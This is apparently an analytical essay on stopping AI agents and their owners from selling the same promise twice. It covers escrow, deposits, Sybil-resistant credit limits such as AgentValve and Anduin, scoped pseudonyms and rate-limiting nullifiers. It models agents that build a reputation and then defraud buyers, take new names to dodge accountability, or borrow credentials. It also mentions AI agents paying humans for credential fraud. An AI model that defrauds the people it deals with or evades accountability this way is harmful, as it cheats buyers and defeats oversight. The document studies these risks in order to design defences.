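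Deciding whether the seller delivered is harder. No pair of signatures can prove non-delivery, so buyers could make false claims and sellers could deny real failures. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes a draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8183, that gives this decision to an evaluator. The buyer pays into escrow, the seller submits its work, and the evaluator decides whether to release the payment or refund it. Escrow lets the seller post a much smaller deposit, since Harrow couldn't run off with money it had never received. But Harrow would have to wait for payment, and the evaluator could be corrupt or wrong.

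Evaluators can also cost more than the deal is worth. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note that AI agents typically pay about $0.01 for an online service, while evaluators may set minimums of $1.

For larger deals, the main cost is tied-up capital. A seller that takes $10,000 in advance and deposits $9,900 can hardly use the prepayment to run its business. A deposit equal to the price may deter the seller from breaking its promise without fully protecting the buyer, who could lose much more than $10,000 by missing a deadline.

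### What reliable linking would save

If a seller's names could be linked, honest sellers would need much less collateral. Friedman and Resnick don't argue this, but it follows from the inequality for deposits and the earlier limit on how much a seller can lose from exposure. The figures below are only illustrative.

Suppose a company has 20 machines and has rented out each one for $10,000 in advance. If buyers must treat every name as disposable, the company needs a deposit of $9,900 for each rental, or $198,000 in total. Now suppose buyers can reliably link all its present and future names, and that a ruined reputation would cost it $150,000. By cheating everyone at once it would gain $200,000, so deterrence requires only

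$150,000 + $100 + D ≥ $200,000.

A deposit of $49,900 is enough. If capital costs the company 8% a year, it saves about $11,800 a year, and it should be willing to pay up to that much for a reliable way to prove that it has no other names.

The saving depends on how reliable the links are. If the company could return under a name that nobody connected to the old one, it would lose less from being exposed, and buyers would again have to demand larger deposits. A seller with no reputation saves nothing on this calculation, but linking would still let buyers see any conflicting promises before they paid.

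### Cashing in a good reputation

This calculation treats the value of a reputation and the gain from cheating as separate, but a more valuable reputation may also give its holder more money to steal. Gatta and colleagues model this problem for AI agents that can abandon one name and take another.

Two variables between 0 and 1 describe the agent's reputation. Its score reflects how well customers have rated it, and its maturity reflects how much recent activity the score is based on, so a perfect score from three customers is worth less than one from three thousand. After each honest period, the new score is (1 − λ) times the old one plus λ times the latest rating, so a small λ means reputation changes slowly. Maturity changes in a similar way. In the numerical examples, the amount of business v the agent attracts is the square root of score times maturity.

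In each period, the agent chooses between two actions:

- **Operate honestly.** It earns a share f of the business it handles and pays for whatever quality of service it provides. Better service raises its future score.
- **Cash in its reputation.** It steals a share θ of the business, pays a reset cost κ, and starts the next period with a poor reputation. The reset cost covers setting up again and the wider expense of rebuilding the business.

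The agent counts income in the next period at β times its value now. In the limiting case where reputation barely changes, an agent that stays honest forever earns fv/(1 − β), while one that cashes in gets θv at once, less the reset cost, plus whatever its new name can earn. More business makes both options more valuable. It makes stealing relatively more attractive if

θ > f/(1 − β).

In the paper's standard example, f is 0.06 and θ is 0.7. The right-hand side is 1.2 if β is 0.95, so a better reputation makes the agent more reluctant to cheat. If β is 0.9, the right-hand side falls to 0.6, and a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. With a reset cost of 0.05, the formula implies that an impatient agent like this stays honest until it handles about 45% of the maximum possible business and then steals, even though its new name will never attract more than 1% of the maximum.

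This model's result differs from Friedman and Resnick's because every meeting in theirs has the same stakes, so veterans can't steal more than newcomers. In a market for agents' services, buyers may entrust the largest sums to the sellers with the best records. This model probably exaggerates the danger, since its buyers award business according to the record without considering when an agent might find it worthwhile to cheat. Real buyers could limit how much they entrust to any one seller.

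Gatta and colleagues also compare an offender that must take a new name with one that keeps its old name and a damaged score. Keeping the old name is often better for the offender, because one bad rating lowers its score only a little and it keeps most of its maturity. In their simulations, forcing offenders to take a new name generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating was profitable. A commitment log can therefore help even when names are replaceable, if buyers stop dealing with a name entirely once they see proof that it made conflicting promises.

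### The side effects of stakes

The researchers then require the agent to put up a stake equal to a share k of its business, which it loses if it steals. Because the stake is proportional, an agent can't reduce its total stake by splitting its business among several names.

Suppose β is 0.9 and locking up a dollar for one period costs the agent three cents. An agent that ignored the future would need a stake of about 61% of its business before honesty paid better than stealing. When future income is included, about 8% is enough at every level of reputation, because the value of the agent's name replaces most of the collateral. But 8% is a best case, in which a new name remains almost worthless. An agent that could rebuild its reputation quickly would need a larger stake.

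Stakes also have costs for honest agents, which must lock up money in every period. If the cost of locking up a dollar exceeds 1 − β, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, because it reduces the profit from staying honest. In the limiting case, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the agent's fees exceed the cost of the stake. The researchers leave open what happens when the stake costs more than the fees.

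Another side effect is poorer service. An agent invests in quality to attract more business, but it has less reason to do so if each additional sale requires a larger stake and is therefore less profitable. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Paying interest on the stake would also help. They base their results on theory and simulation, without data from a real market, and leave the problem of one principal using several names at once for later work.

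### Why copied markets defeat ordinary scores

Buyers could extend credit to sellers with good records instead of demanding a deposit, but sellers can create records by dealing with themselves. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that this defeats a large class of reputation scores, whatever formula they use.

A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings between names and not on the names themselves. Suppose Calder has the best score in the market. Harrow creates a copy of every name and has the copies rate one another exactly as the originals did. The false Calder has the same position among the copies as the real Calder has among the originals, so any symmetric formula must give both the same score. Harrow now owns a name that matches the best reputation in the market, without having served a customer. The only symmetric scores that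 resist this attack are those that never distinguish between sellers.

A buyer can avoid the problem by measuring trust from its own position, as players did in Feldman and colleagues' file-sharing simulations. The copied market may look identical to the real one, but the buyer has never dealt with anyone in it.

The idea becomes a credit limit if each link has a capacity in dollars. Suppose Ana trusts Ben with up to $100 and Ben trusts Carla with up to $40. Ana can extend $40 of credit to Carla through Ben, and more if other routes exist. The maximum flow is the most that all the routes can carry together. A set of links whose removal would disconnect Ana from Carla is called a cut, and the maximum flow can't exceed the total capacity of any cut.

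Let H be the honest participants, A all the names that one principal controls, and c(u, v) the capacity of the link from u to v. The credit that can reach the principal is at most

the sum of c(u, v) over all u in H and v in A.

This limit doesn't depend on the number of names in A. If honest participants have two links, each worth $10, to the principal's names, the limit is $20. The principal can create 10,000 more names and claim that they trust one another with millions, but every dollar of outside credit must still pass through those two links. SybilGuard limits how many false names honest users accept, whereas this method limits the total money the false names can obtain.

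### AgentValve

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, apply this limit to payments between AI agents. They build on Bazaar, an earlier system that used maximum flow to limit fraud in online marketplaces. A payment in AgentValve goes through the following steps:

1. The buyer's software looks for routes to the seller with enough unused capacity to carry the payment.
2. A program on a blockchain checks the routes, transfers the money and reserves the capacity, so that no other payment can use it.
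3. If the buyer reports that it is satisfied, the program releases the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the amount paid. If the buyer reports a failure, the program removes the reserved capacity for good. If the buyer gives a neutral report or misses the deadline, the program releases the capacity without adding a link.

A new seller gets its first capacity from a trusted starting participant by paying a non-refundable fee equal to that capacity. For these first sales, the fee alone satisfies F + D ≥ X, so no deposit is needed.

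Suppose Harrow pays $10,000 for its first link and connects its other two keys behind it. When the first buyer pays $10,000, the payment reserves the whole link. The other two buyers may be dealing with different keys, but they can't pay because no route has spare capacity. This stops the double sale without anyone discovering that the keys share an owner.

The protection weakens as Harrow earns trust. If Harrow serves the first buyer honestly, that buyer's report releases the original $10,000 and adds another $10,000. Harrow can then obtain $20,000 across its names, enough to sell the next night twice if the buyers have suitable routes. After two honest sales to different buyers, it can obtain $30,000. Gatta and colleagues describe the same danger, in which good conduct increases the amount a seller can later steal.

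To test the system, Zhang and colleagues built a network from Ethereum transactions between 29 January and 2 August 2026. They kept 12,527 payments between owners of registered agents, worth 169 ether in total, or about $423,000 at the exchange rate they used. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links. They assumed that every payment had satisfied the buyer, so the network's capacities are optimistic.

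They then chose five parts of the network to act as cheats and attached up to 10,000 false names to each. Under two simple rules that counted positive reviews or the value of reviewed deals, 10,000 names could get 10,000 times as much money as one. Under AgentValve, the total stayed the same however many names were added. This result follows from the mathematics, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software applies the limit correctly.

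The test of honest payments is more informative. The researchers tried 100 payments, none larger than the median link's capacity of about $12. Even with no limit on the number or length of routes, the network could not carry 44% of them. With up to eight routes of at most ten links each, the system accepted 50%. A $10,000 payment to Harrow would need about four ether, while 99% of links could carry no more than about 1.6. In an artificial network with 8,192 participants and many more links, the system accepted every test payment under the same route limits, so the problem may shrink as the market grows.

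The technology itself is cheap. Approving a payment over one direct link cost about $0.04 to $0.21, roughly three times the computing charge for an ordinary transfer of digital money.

Malicious buyers can also damage the network by falsely reporting failures, because each report removes capacity from every link on the route. AgentValve limits this by making buyers pay honest sellers before they gain the capacity to attack. If routes can have ten links, an attacker can destroy at most nine dollars of capacity between honest participants for each dollar paid. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a refund can return the attacker's money without removing the capacity the payment created, so an attack may cost less. The network is also fragile because it depends on a few central links. Removing the most important one disconnected 11.8% of the pairs of owners who could previously reach each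 other.

### Anduin

Ramji and colleagues use a similar method to rate sellers rather than to approve payments. They collected data on 66 million payments made between 23 March and 26 August 2026 through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. The payments came from 162,882 buyer addresses, went to 50,390 sellers and totaled only $6.1 million.

Anduin rates an unfamiliar seller by tracing routes from the buyer to a seller it already uses, from there to another customer of that seller, and on to the unfamiliar seller. The amounts paid determine the capacity of each link. Suppose a buyer has paid its usual seller $4. One other customer has paid $8 each to that seller and to the new one, and another has paid $1 to each. Ramji and colleagues calculate three ratings:

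- Maximum flow gives 4, because everything must pass through the buyer's own $4 link.
- The summed rating gives 5, because it applies the $4 limit to each customer separately and adds the results, 4 and 1.
- The amplified rating gives 8, because it doubles the buyer's link when two customers recommend the same seller, and lets them share the larger capacity.

A cheat can create false customers, but their payments to the cheat don't count until they have also paid the buyer's usual sellers. If they spend m dollars with those sellers, none of the three ratings can exceed m, however many false customers there are. The proof assumes that the buyer's usual sellers are honest and that no honest customer has ever paid the cheat. Harrow wouldn't meet the second condition, because it owns a real machine and may have satisfied many customers before selling a night twice. The limit therefore applies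 only to a reputation built entirely from false customers, not to one that a seller earned honestly and later abused.

The researchers tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later tried a new seller. They checked how often each method ranked that seller first, and calculated how much a cheat would have to spend to reach first place. They compared the ratings with a standard method that counts how many customers a new seller shares with the buyer's usual sellers. The percentages and costs for the three Anduin ratings use the same weighting of payments.

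| Rating | Ranked the buyer's next seller first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of first place with the largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $1.86 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $289 |
| Summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $289 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $291 |

Maximum flow made poor recommendations because many sellers' ratings reached the buyer's own spending limit and tied for first place. The amplified rating predicted the buyers' choices almost as well as the standard method and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Manipulating it cost 20% of the 813 buyers' total spending, but a cheat targeting only the largest buyer needed to spend just 2.3% of that buyer's $12,612.

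Even these figures may overstate the cost of cheating. The calculation counts payments to honest sellers as a complete loss, although the cheat receives their services and may have a use for them.

Anduin limits a seller's rating but not how much a buyer then pays. Where most payments are about a cent, spending $291 to deceive one buyer may not be worthwhile. But if the buyer trusted a high rating and prepaid $10,000 for a machine, the cheat would make back the $291 many times over. AgentValve prevents this by refusing payments that exceed the available credit.

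### Conflicts within the limits

AgentValve limits the losses possible at one time, but a patient cheat can take more than that over several months. Each reported failure uses up capacity, but Zhang and colleagues point out that if a buyer doesn't notice a problem before the deadline, the system restores the capacity and the cheat can use it again. They suggest setting different deadlines for different services, but longer deadlines also tie up honest sellers' credit.

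The data broker who sells the same "exclusive" dataset to three funds would do even better. Each fund receives a working file and reports that it is satisfied, so the system increases the broker's credit after every sale. A deposit against non-delivery wouldn't help either, because the broker always delivers. The funds could recover a deposit only by proving that the broker had sold the data to someone else, which is hard to do because the broker made each sale under a different key.

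Financial limits also don't apply to promises that involve no payment to the promiser. A manufacturer's agent might promise two retailers that each will be the only one in the region to stock a product. If the retailers pay nothing until the goods arrive, there is no prepayment to insure and no credit to limit. Each retailer may still spend heavily on advertising because it believes it has no local competitor. A retailer could ask for a deposit to cover that spending, but to claim the money it would have to show that both promises came from the same manufacturer.

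## One pseudonym per principal, without a name

Deposits and credit limits protect buyers against non-delivery, but they don't show that two promises came from the same seller. To expose a broker who delivers three "exclusive" copies of one dataset, the log has to link the broker's entries to one another, but not to the broker's real name. Cryptographers have several ways to give each participant a single untraceable pseudonym, which could let the log's readers see that the same person made two promises without learning who it is.

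### Privacy advice that hides double promises

Honest sellers have good reasons not to use one public name for everything. If every entry carried Harrow's name, competitors could see how many nights it sells and when its machine stands idle. The World Wide Web Consortium's *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.0* is a standard for identifiers that people can create without a central registry. To prevent this kind of tracking, it recommends pairwise identifiers, each used in only one relationship.

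Under this advice, Harrow would deal with each of its three buyers under a different identifier, which is how it hid the triple sale. W3C also warns against reusing keys, since a shared key links two identifiers as surely as a shared name does. It suggests using a contact address that many unrelated people share, so that the address doesn't reveal which identifiers belong to the same party. A monitor looking for split identities depends on clues such as shared keys and contact addresses, and a seller that follows the advice removes them whether or not it has anything to hide.

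The holder also decides when to be recognized. W3C expects people to show the same identifier to several parties only when they want those parties to link their dealings with that person. A seller planning a double sale won't want that. PPC Land's *w3c introduces new standard for digital identity verification* reports that a later W3C specification also recommends pairwise identifiers, so agents built on these standards may use many names by default.

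But buyers don't need to know everything that pairwise identifiers hide. Harrow's second buyer needs to know whether the seller has already promised that night to somebody else, not what the seller did with its other nights.

### Once-in-a-lifetime identifiers

Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise between one public name and unlimited private ones. An intermediary issues "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, at most one per participant in each "arena", such as a group of related forums. Participants can still create ordinary names, but others can see that these are ordinary.

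In their model, players cooperate with holders of special identifiers who have behaved well and defect against everyone else. Players with ordinary identifiers earn nothing, so everyone chooses a special one, and a player without one is suspected of planning to cheat and return under a new name. Newcomers no longer have to accept defection from established players before those players cooperate with them. With a tenth of the players leaving in each period, the average payoff rises from 0.947 to almost 1. Unlike an entry fee, the arrangement works for both rich and poor players.

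This result describes a market where everybody already distrusts ordinary names, but doesn't explain how a market gets there. The first buyers to insist on special identifiers would find hardly any sellers. Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, suggest a gradual route, where online services still admit ordinary accounts but exempt certified ones from the waiting periods and puzzles. Buyers using a commitment log could similarly ask certified sellers for smaller deposits.

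If the intermediary knew which identifier belonged to whom, participants would have to trust it with their secrets. A blind signature avoids this. Friedman and Resnick explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. Harrow writes its new identifier on a letter, seals the letter in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with its real name.
2. The intermediary checks the signature and makes sure that Harrow has no identifier for this arena yet. It then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
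3. Harrow takes out the letter and shows it to others as proof that the identifier is genuine.

In the electronic version, the identifier is a new public key, and Harrow seals the envelope by multiplying the key by a random factor. In a toy example using RSA, a widely used signature scheme, all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 33. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to a secret exponent, 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it.

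Suppose Harrow's identifier is 5 and its random number is 2. Harrow multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The intermediary raises 7 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 28. Harrow divides 28 by 2 to get 14. This is a valid signature on 5, because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves 5 when divided by 33. The intermediary never sees 5 or 14, and the 7 it sees could equally have come from identifier 13 and random number 4.

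The intermediary can still guess who owns an identifier from when it first appears. If a new identifier appears in the log an hour after Harrow's request, it probably belongs to Harrow, so Friedman and Resnick advise participants to wait for a random time before using theirs. A dishonest intermediary could also sign each participant's identifier with a different key and recognize it by that key later. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), a design for proving anonymously that a person is using a web browser, prevents this by having everyone use the same published key.

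Choosing the size of the arena is harder. In a wide arena, a bad reputation affects more of its owner's activities, but the arena also links activities that people want to keep separate. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a seller of sex toys may not want to sell children's toys under the same pseudonym. If the arena were the entire commitment log, any buyer who knew it was dealing with Harrow could look up every promise Harrow had made. If "machine rental" and "cloud services" were separate arenas, Harrow could sell the same night in both.

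### A tag for each subject

A scoped pseudonym can make the arena as narrow as the subject of one promise. The holder needs only one credential, from which its software calculates a different identifier for every scope. In a commitment log, the method could work as follows:

1. Harrow chooses a large random secret, s, and gives an issuer a hash of it.
2. The issuer checks that Harrow has no credential yet and adds the hash to a public list.
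3. To make a promise about a subject x, such as "the signer's only machine, Friday night", Harrow's software combines s and x in a hash function. The result is a tag.
4. Harrow enters the promise in the log with the tag and a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces readers of a statement without revealing the facts behind it. Here it proves that the tag comes from x and from one of the secrets on the issuer's list, but not from which one.
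5. Before paying, the buyer checks the proof and searches the log for the tag.

If Harrow promises x again, the calculation gives the same tag, whichever key signs the entry. A promise about another subject gets an unrelated tag, and so does another seller's promise about x. Readers who see two conflicting entries with the same tag know that the same seller made both, but they can't tell what else that seller has promised.

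This method works where an index of things fails. Honest sellers who each promise "the only machine the signer has that night" get different tags because each has a different secret. Harrow's three entries all have the same tag. A manufacturer that promised each of two retailers that it would supply nobody else in the region would produce the same tag for exclusive supply there both times.

The tag has to depend on the subject as well as the secret. Porcelli criticizes MoLE, a draft web protocol in which a credential produces the same tag at every site during a given period. Such a tag either lets sites recognize the same visitor or limits the visitor to one site. In a commitment log, a tag that didn't depend on the subject would either link all of Harrow's promises for the month or allow Harrow only one.

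However, Harrow couldn't build a reputation with narrow tags alone. Even after it had kept its promises for ten years, its next entry would carry a tag that nobody had seen before. Whenever Harrow wanted its record to count, it could add a second tag with a wider scope, such as all its machine rentals that year. Buyers could then tell that those rentals belonged to the same principal, so Harrow would give up some privacy in return for better treatment than a newcomer gets.

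The subject must also be the same string every time, so the log should build x from fixed fields. Promises for overlapping periods, such as "Friday night" and "the whole week", conflict but give different tags, so a promise of a week would need seven tags, one for each night.

### Losing the secret on the second use

A repeated tag helps a buyer who sees it before paying. If Harrow collects all three payments before the entries appear, the tag proves only that some unnamed seller cheated. *Semaphore RLN, rate limiting nullifier*, a proposal for anonymous messaging systems, begins with this problem. In such systems, the one-use tag is called a nullifier. It limits how often a person can send a message, but nobody can punish anyone who exceeds the limit, because nothing connects the message to its sender.

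*Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1988) addresses a version of this problem in digital money. It describes a coin that keeps its owner anonymous if spent once but reveals the owner if spent twice. Each coin contains many pairs of numbers. Either number in a pair looks random, but together they give the owner's account number. When the owner pays, the shop picks one number at random from each pair.

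One payment therefore doesn't reveal the owner's account number. If the owner copies the coin and pays a second shop, that shop will almost certainly pick the other number from at least one pair, and the bank can then combine the two numbers to recover the account number. With 20 pairs, the chance that both shops make identical choices is about one in a million. Before issuing a coin, the bank has the customer open a random sample of pairs to check that they contain the account number.

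Rate-limiting nullifiers do the same with a straight line. The version in Vac's *rln v1*, a technical specification, can be written for a commitment log with H for the hash function and m for a number computed from the text of the promise:

- slope: a = H(s, x)
- tag: T = H(a)
- value published with the entry: v = s + a × m

The secret is the height at which the line starts, and each entry reveals one point on the line. Two different promises about the same subject give two points, which are enough for anyone to draw the line and find the secret.

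For example, suppose the secret is 7, the slope is 3, and only remainders after division by 11 are kept. Harrow's promise to the first buyer has the number 2, so the value is 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2. Its promise to the second buyer has the number 5, so the value is 7 + 3 × 5 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 0.

A reader of both entries can calculate the secret. From the first entry to the second, the number rises by 3 and the value changes by −2, so three times the slope must leave the same remainder as −2 when divided by 11. That remainder is 9, so the slope is 3. Working back from the first entry gives 2 − 3 × 2 = −4, which leaves a remainder of 7, the secret.

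A reader with only the first entry can't do this, because each of the 11 possible secrets fits that entry with exactly one slope. For example, the secret could be 0 with a slope of 1, or 10 with a slope of 7. In the real scheme, the slope depends on the secret, so a reader could test guesses against the tag, but there are far too many possible secrets to try.

The two promises must also have different numbers. If Harrow sent all its buyers the same text without naming them, every entry would give the same point and the secret would stay hidden. Each promise should therefore include the buyer's own random number, which serves the same purpose as the shop's random choice in digital cash.

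Once readers know the secret, they can hash it to find Harrow's credential on the issuer's list, and the issuer can cancel that credential. They can also calculate Harrow's tag for any other subject and so identify its other promises, including the honest ones. A cheated buyer can ask the issuer for Harrow's name and sue if the issuer recorded who registered each hash, but nobody may be able to supply the name if the issuer used blind signatures.

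Systems of this kind can still punish an anonymous offender through a stake, a deposit that the holder makes when joining. Gürel, Şen and Yayla (2026), in *Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling*, explain that the secret revealed by a violation makes it possible to take the member's stake. In a commitment log, cancelling an irreplaceable credential would add to that loss. With replaceable names, Harrow could lose at most (V − V₀) + F, because it could buy a new name and start again. If it can't get a second credential, it loses V, the entire value of its future business in the log, as well as the stake D. Cheating then doesn't pay if

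V + D ≥ the gain from the extra promises.

If Harrow's future business is worth $15,000 and the double sales bring in $20,000, a stake of $5,000 is enough, provided exposure is certain. Deposits against non-delivery came to $9,900 for each buyer, though they also protect buyers from a seller that breaks only one promise. The stake would have to be larger if Harrow could reach more buyers before its first entry appeared. With ten buyers, the gain would be $90,000 and the stake $75,000.

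Companies with several machines need a higher limit. The documentation of Rate-Limiting Nullifier, an open-source project, explains that the underlying technique can split a secret into many parts so that any set of them of a chosen size is enough to recover it. A credential for eight machines could allow eight promises a night and reveal the secret at the ninth. This would catch overselling, which an ordinary search for conflicting pairs misses. But the issuer would have to know how many machines the company had and update the limit whenever the company bought or sold one.

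Double-authentication-preventing signatures, which Poettering and Stebila introduced in 2014, build a similar penalty into the signature itself. The signer divides each message into a subject and a content, and anyone who sees two signatures on the same subject with different contents can extract the signing key. They proposed them for certificate authorities, among other uses, so that an authority would expose its signing key if it certified two different keys for one website. Like the accountable assertions that burn a Bitcoin deposit, these signatures work only against a signer that uses the same key both times. Harrow avoids the penalty by using a second key, but that doesn't work against the line, because every key it uses depends on the same certified secret.

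Exposure is a harsh penalty for companies whose sub-agents accidentally sell the same night twice. A log could use only the tags, which warn buyers of a conflict without destroying the seller's credential. Refunds or deposits could then cover any double sales that still happen.

### One credential each

All of this assumes that Harrow has only one secret on the list. The mathematics can't guarantee that, so the log still depends on a trusted issuer, as Douceur argued, to recognize Harrow when it applies a second time.

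Limiting each principal to one pseudonym is harder with several issuers. Porcelli shows that if a site accepts more than one issuer, a visitor can have as many identities there as all the issuers together allow. A log that accepted four issuers, each strictly enforcing one credential per company, would give Harrow four tags for Friday night, one more than it needs. Friedman and Resnick conclude that issuers can't compete for the same arena unless they share their customer lists. They propose auctioning the right to be the only issuer, with a fixed price and a deadline for each request, so that competition among bidders removes most of the monopoly profit.

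The issuer could also cheat by giving a friend two credentials or creating some for itself. Friedman and Resnick recommend regular audits. A public list of credentials would help a little, because anyone could count them. If only 5,000 companies were eligible and the list had 5,300 entries, at least 300 would be false. But if only 3,000 companies had joined, the issuer could add 2,000 false entries without the total exceeding 5,000.

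Replacements are another way to get a second tag. Companies sometimes lose keys or have them stolen, so the issuer has to offer new credentials. Harrow could promise Friday night, report its secret as stolen, and promise Friday again with a new secret and a new tag. To prevent this, the issuer could make a replacement valid only for nights that weren't yet on sale when it cancelled the old credential. Honest victims of theft then couldn't sell for a while. Credentials that expire each year raise the same problem in January, unless the seller has to use the credential for the year of the promised night.

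### Borrowed credentials

Harrow can also borrow other people's credentials without involving the issuer. W3C points out that whoever receives an identifier's secret key gains control of the identifier, and that cryptography alone can't show who is using it. Friedman and Resnick expect most people to refuse to lend their true identities once those are widely used online.

Experience with Idena, a system that verified unique humans by having them take tests at the same time, suggests otherwise. Porcelli cites Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), who found that many accounts belonged to hidden pools. The organizers of most pools paid the account holders for the use of their keys, if they paid them at all. In May 2022, just 23 entities held roughly 40% or more of all accounts.

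Borrowing a credential may be cheap. Porcelli also cites Mehta's study of a marketplace where AI agents offer rewards to human workers. The tasks included credential fraud and getting around authentication, and the median reward was $25. At that price, Harrow could borrow two credentials for $50 and make $20,000.

Exposure on the second use does little to discourage lending secrets, because each borrowed secret is used for only one promise about Friday night and the lenders keep their stakes. Handing over the secret itself is risky, since the borrower could deliberately make conflicting promises with it, but lenders can instead keep it on their own computers and produce tags on request.

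Researchers have looked for ways to make lending a credential riskier for the lender. Porcelli describes non-transferable tokens that would let the borrower steal the lender's secret if the lender helped redeem a token, but no standard includes them. In a commitment log, the threat of a lawsuit might work better. If the issuer can reveal the name behind a credential after a broken promise, someone who lent theirs for $25 could face a claim for $10,000. This would deter people with assets to lose, but not those who are too poor to be worth suing or who live beyond the court's reach.

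### Unique people and unique sellers

Most work on uniqueness aims to give each human being one credential. Ford and Strauss propose "pseudonym parties", which rely on nobody being able to be in two places at once. Local groups around the world would hold parties on the same day each year. Everyone who came would receive a certificate and a hand stamp that lasted several days, so they couldn't collect a second certificate at another party. The certificate would let its holder open one account at each participating online service.

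Attendees wouldn't have to show identification. Ford (2015), in *Let's verify real people, not real names*, adds that they could even wear masks. He argues that most of an abuser's power comes from having many pseudonyms, so services can limit abuse without learning who anyone is. Ford and Strauss expect the parties to be affordable, based on a comparison with elections, which cost about $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries. Their version protects privacy less than a blind signature would, because the organizers' server can link accounts that belong to the same certificate. The organizers could also print more certificates than there were attendees.

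Other designs identify people by their bodies or by official documents. World, a private project, scans irises and by its own count has verified about 18 million people. In 2024, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a general form of the idea, called personhood credentials. As Porcelli summarizes the proposal, each issuer gives an eligible person at most one credential, and the holder can prove that they have one without revealing who they are.

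The European Union may come closest to providing such credentials on a large scale. Its member states must offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026, with identity data that is unique to each person within the country. The wallet must also be able to create a separate pseudonym for each service. But under the current technical plan, users can delete a pseudonym and create another, and one person may have several wallets. Porcelli reports that the plan doesn't yet support the required limit of one pseudonym per person.

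Even a perfect system of this kind would give one tag to each person, not to each seller. Harrow is a company, so it can't enroll through an iris scan or a hand stamp. If the log accepted its employees' credentials instead, three employees could each promise Friday night under a different tag, and Harrow wouldn't have to pay outsiders. Conversely, a manager who signed for two unrelated companies would give both the same tag, and the two companies' honest promises would appear in the log as a conflict.

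Credentials for humans don't limit the number of agents either. Porcelli's design deliberately lets people delegate to software, and a site can't tell whether a visitor is the person or the program. A commitment log could work with any number of agents if they all used their principal's secret, because their conflicting promises would share a tag. The log could miss conflicts if some agents had credentials of their own.

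*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a study of AI agents on blockchains, makes the related point that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to agents, because anyone can copy an agent's capabilities at almost no cost. It suggests that a uniqueness test for agents might use model fingerprints, statements from their operators, or collateral. For a commitment log, the operators' statements are the most useful, because they identify the party that should have only one credential.

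Giving that party a single secret is a problem for a company with many sub-agents. Gürel and colleagues observe that standard rate-limiting nullifiers tie identity, authority to act and liability for the penalty to one key with one owner. If Harrow copied its secret to a dozen sub-agents, a thief who broke into any of them could destroy the company's credential. Harrow could instead keep the secret in one signing service and have every sub-agent send its promises there to be signed. The service could also serve as a shared calendar by refusing to sign a second promise for the same night.

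To issue such credentials to companies, an issuer would need a list on which each company appeared only once. Official registers of organizations are the obvious place to look.

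## Binding agents to accountable organizations

Company registers already give each company its own number, and a log's operator could require every promise to carry the number of the organization behind it. Chan and colleagues call the general idea identity binding, which means authenticating a legal identity, such as a person's or a corporation's, and then linking it to an agent or its actions. License plates work similarly, because a registry connects each plate to a driver.

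An agent can be bound to an identity that isn't public. Chan and colleagues suggest that only authorized parties might be able to look it up, for example to take legal action, or that outsiders might learn only that a real person is responsible.

Because a log is used to judge conflicts by principal, it also doesn't need to distinguish one agent from another. It needs only what *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article, calls "thin" identification, which ties every action to a human principal, rather than "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals.

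### Why authentication is not enough

Suppose a reputable authority checks Harrow's registration papers three times and issues three genuine certificates, one for each of Harrow's websites. If Harrow's agents sell the same Friday night to three buyers, using a different certificate each time, each buyer knows that the seller is a real company, but a search of the log for any one certificate still finds only one promise.

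A buyer who authenticates a seller learns something about one promise. To find a conflict, the buyer has to know whether two promises came from the same organization. Write g(e) for the organization's identifier in entry e. Searching by identifier finds every real conflict only if entries with the same principal, p(e) = p(e′), always have the same identifier, g(e) = g(e′). Harrow can get around such a search, or around its consequences, in five ways, and each leads to a requirement:

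1. Harrow obtains several genuine credentials and uses a different one for each promise. To stop this, each organization needs a single root identifier to which all its credentials lead back.
2. Harrow lets one agent sell without any credential. Every agent able to make promises must therefore carry the root identifier.
3. Harrow sells the night once itself and once through a subsidiary that has its own root identifier. The register must show which organizations are affiliates.
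4. Harrow collects the money, then sells or closes the company and trades under another. The register must record transfers and closures with their dates, so that buyers can see who is responsible for outstanding promises.
5. Harrow uses one root identifier throughout, but has no assets and operates where no court will enforce the buyers' claims. The organization must be within reach of some sanction.

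Affiliates should keep separate root identifiers, with a second field naming their group. Conflicting promises under one root identifier are evidence of a double sale, but conflicts between affiliates in the same group may be innocent and are only a reason to ask questions.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, explain why an agent's identity has to lead to someone a court can hold responsible. Monitoring, reputation and preventive controls can reduce harm, but none gives the victim someone to sue. They add that even a specific legal person may be a stand-in for whoever was really responsible.

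The ability to sue may not deter fraud either. Suppose Harrow's two disappointed buyers each have an even chance of recovering their $10,000 in court. Harrow expects to repay $10,000 of the $20,000 it gained, so the fraud is still profitable. If Harrow can't replace its root identifier, it may also lose its future business, which was worth $15,000 in an earlier example. Its total expected loss would then be $25,000, enough to deter the fraud if exposure is certain.

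### Existing schemes

Website certificates are the most familiar way to authenticate an organization. A domain-validated certificate shows only that its holder controls a domain name, which costs a few dollars a year. For an organization-validated certificate, the issuing authority also checks the organization's name and location. But a company can hold any number of these certificates from different authorities, so they don't provide a root identifier.

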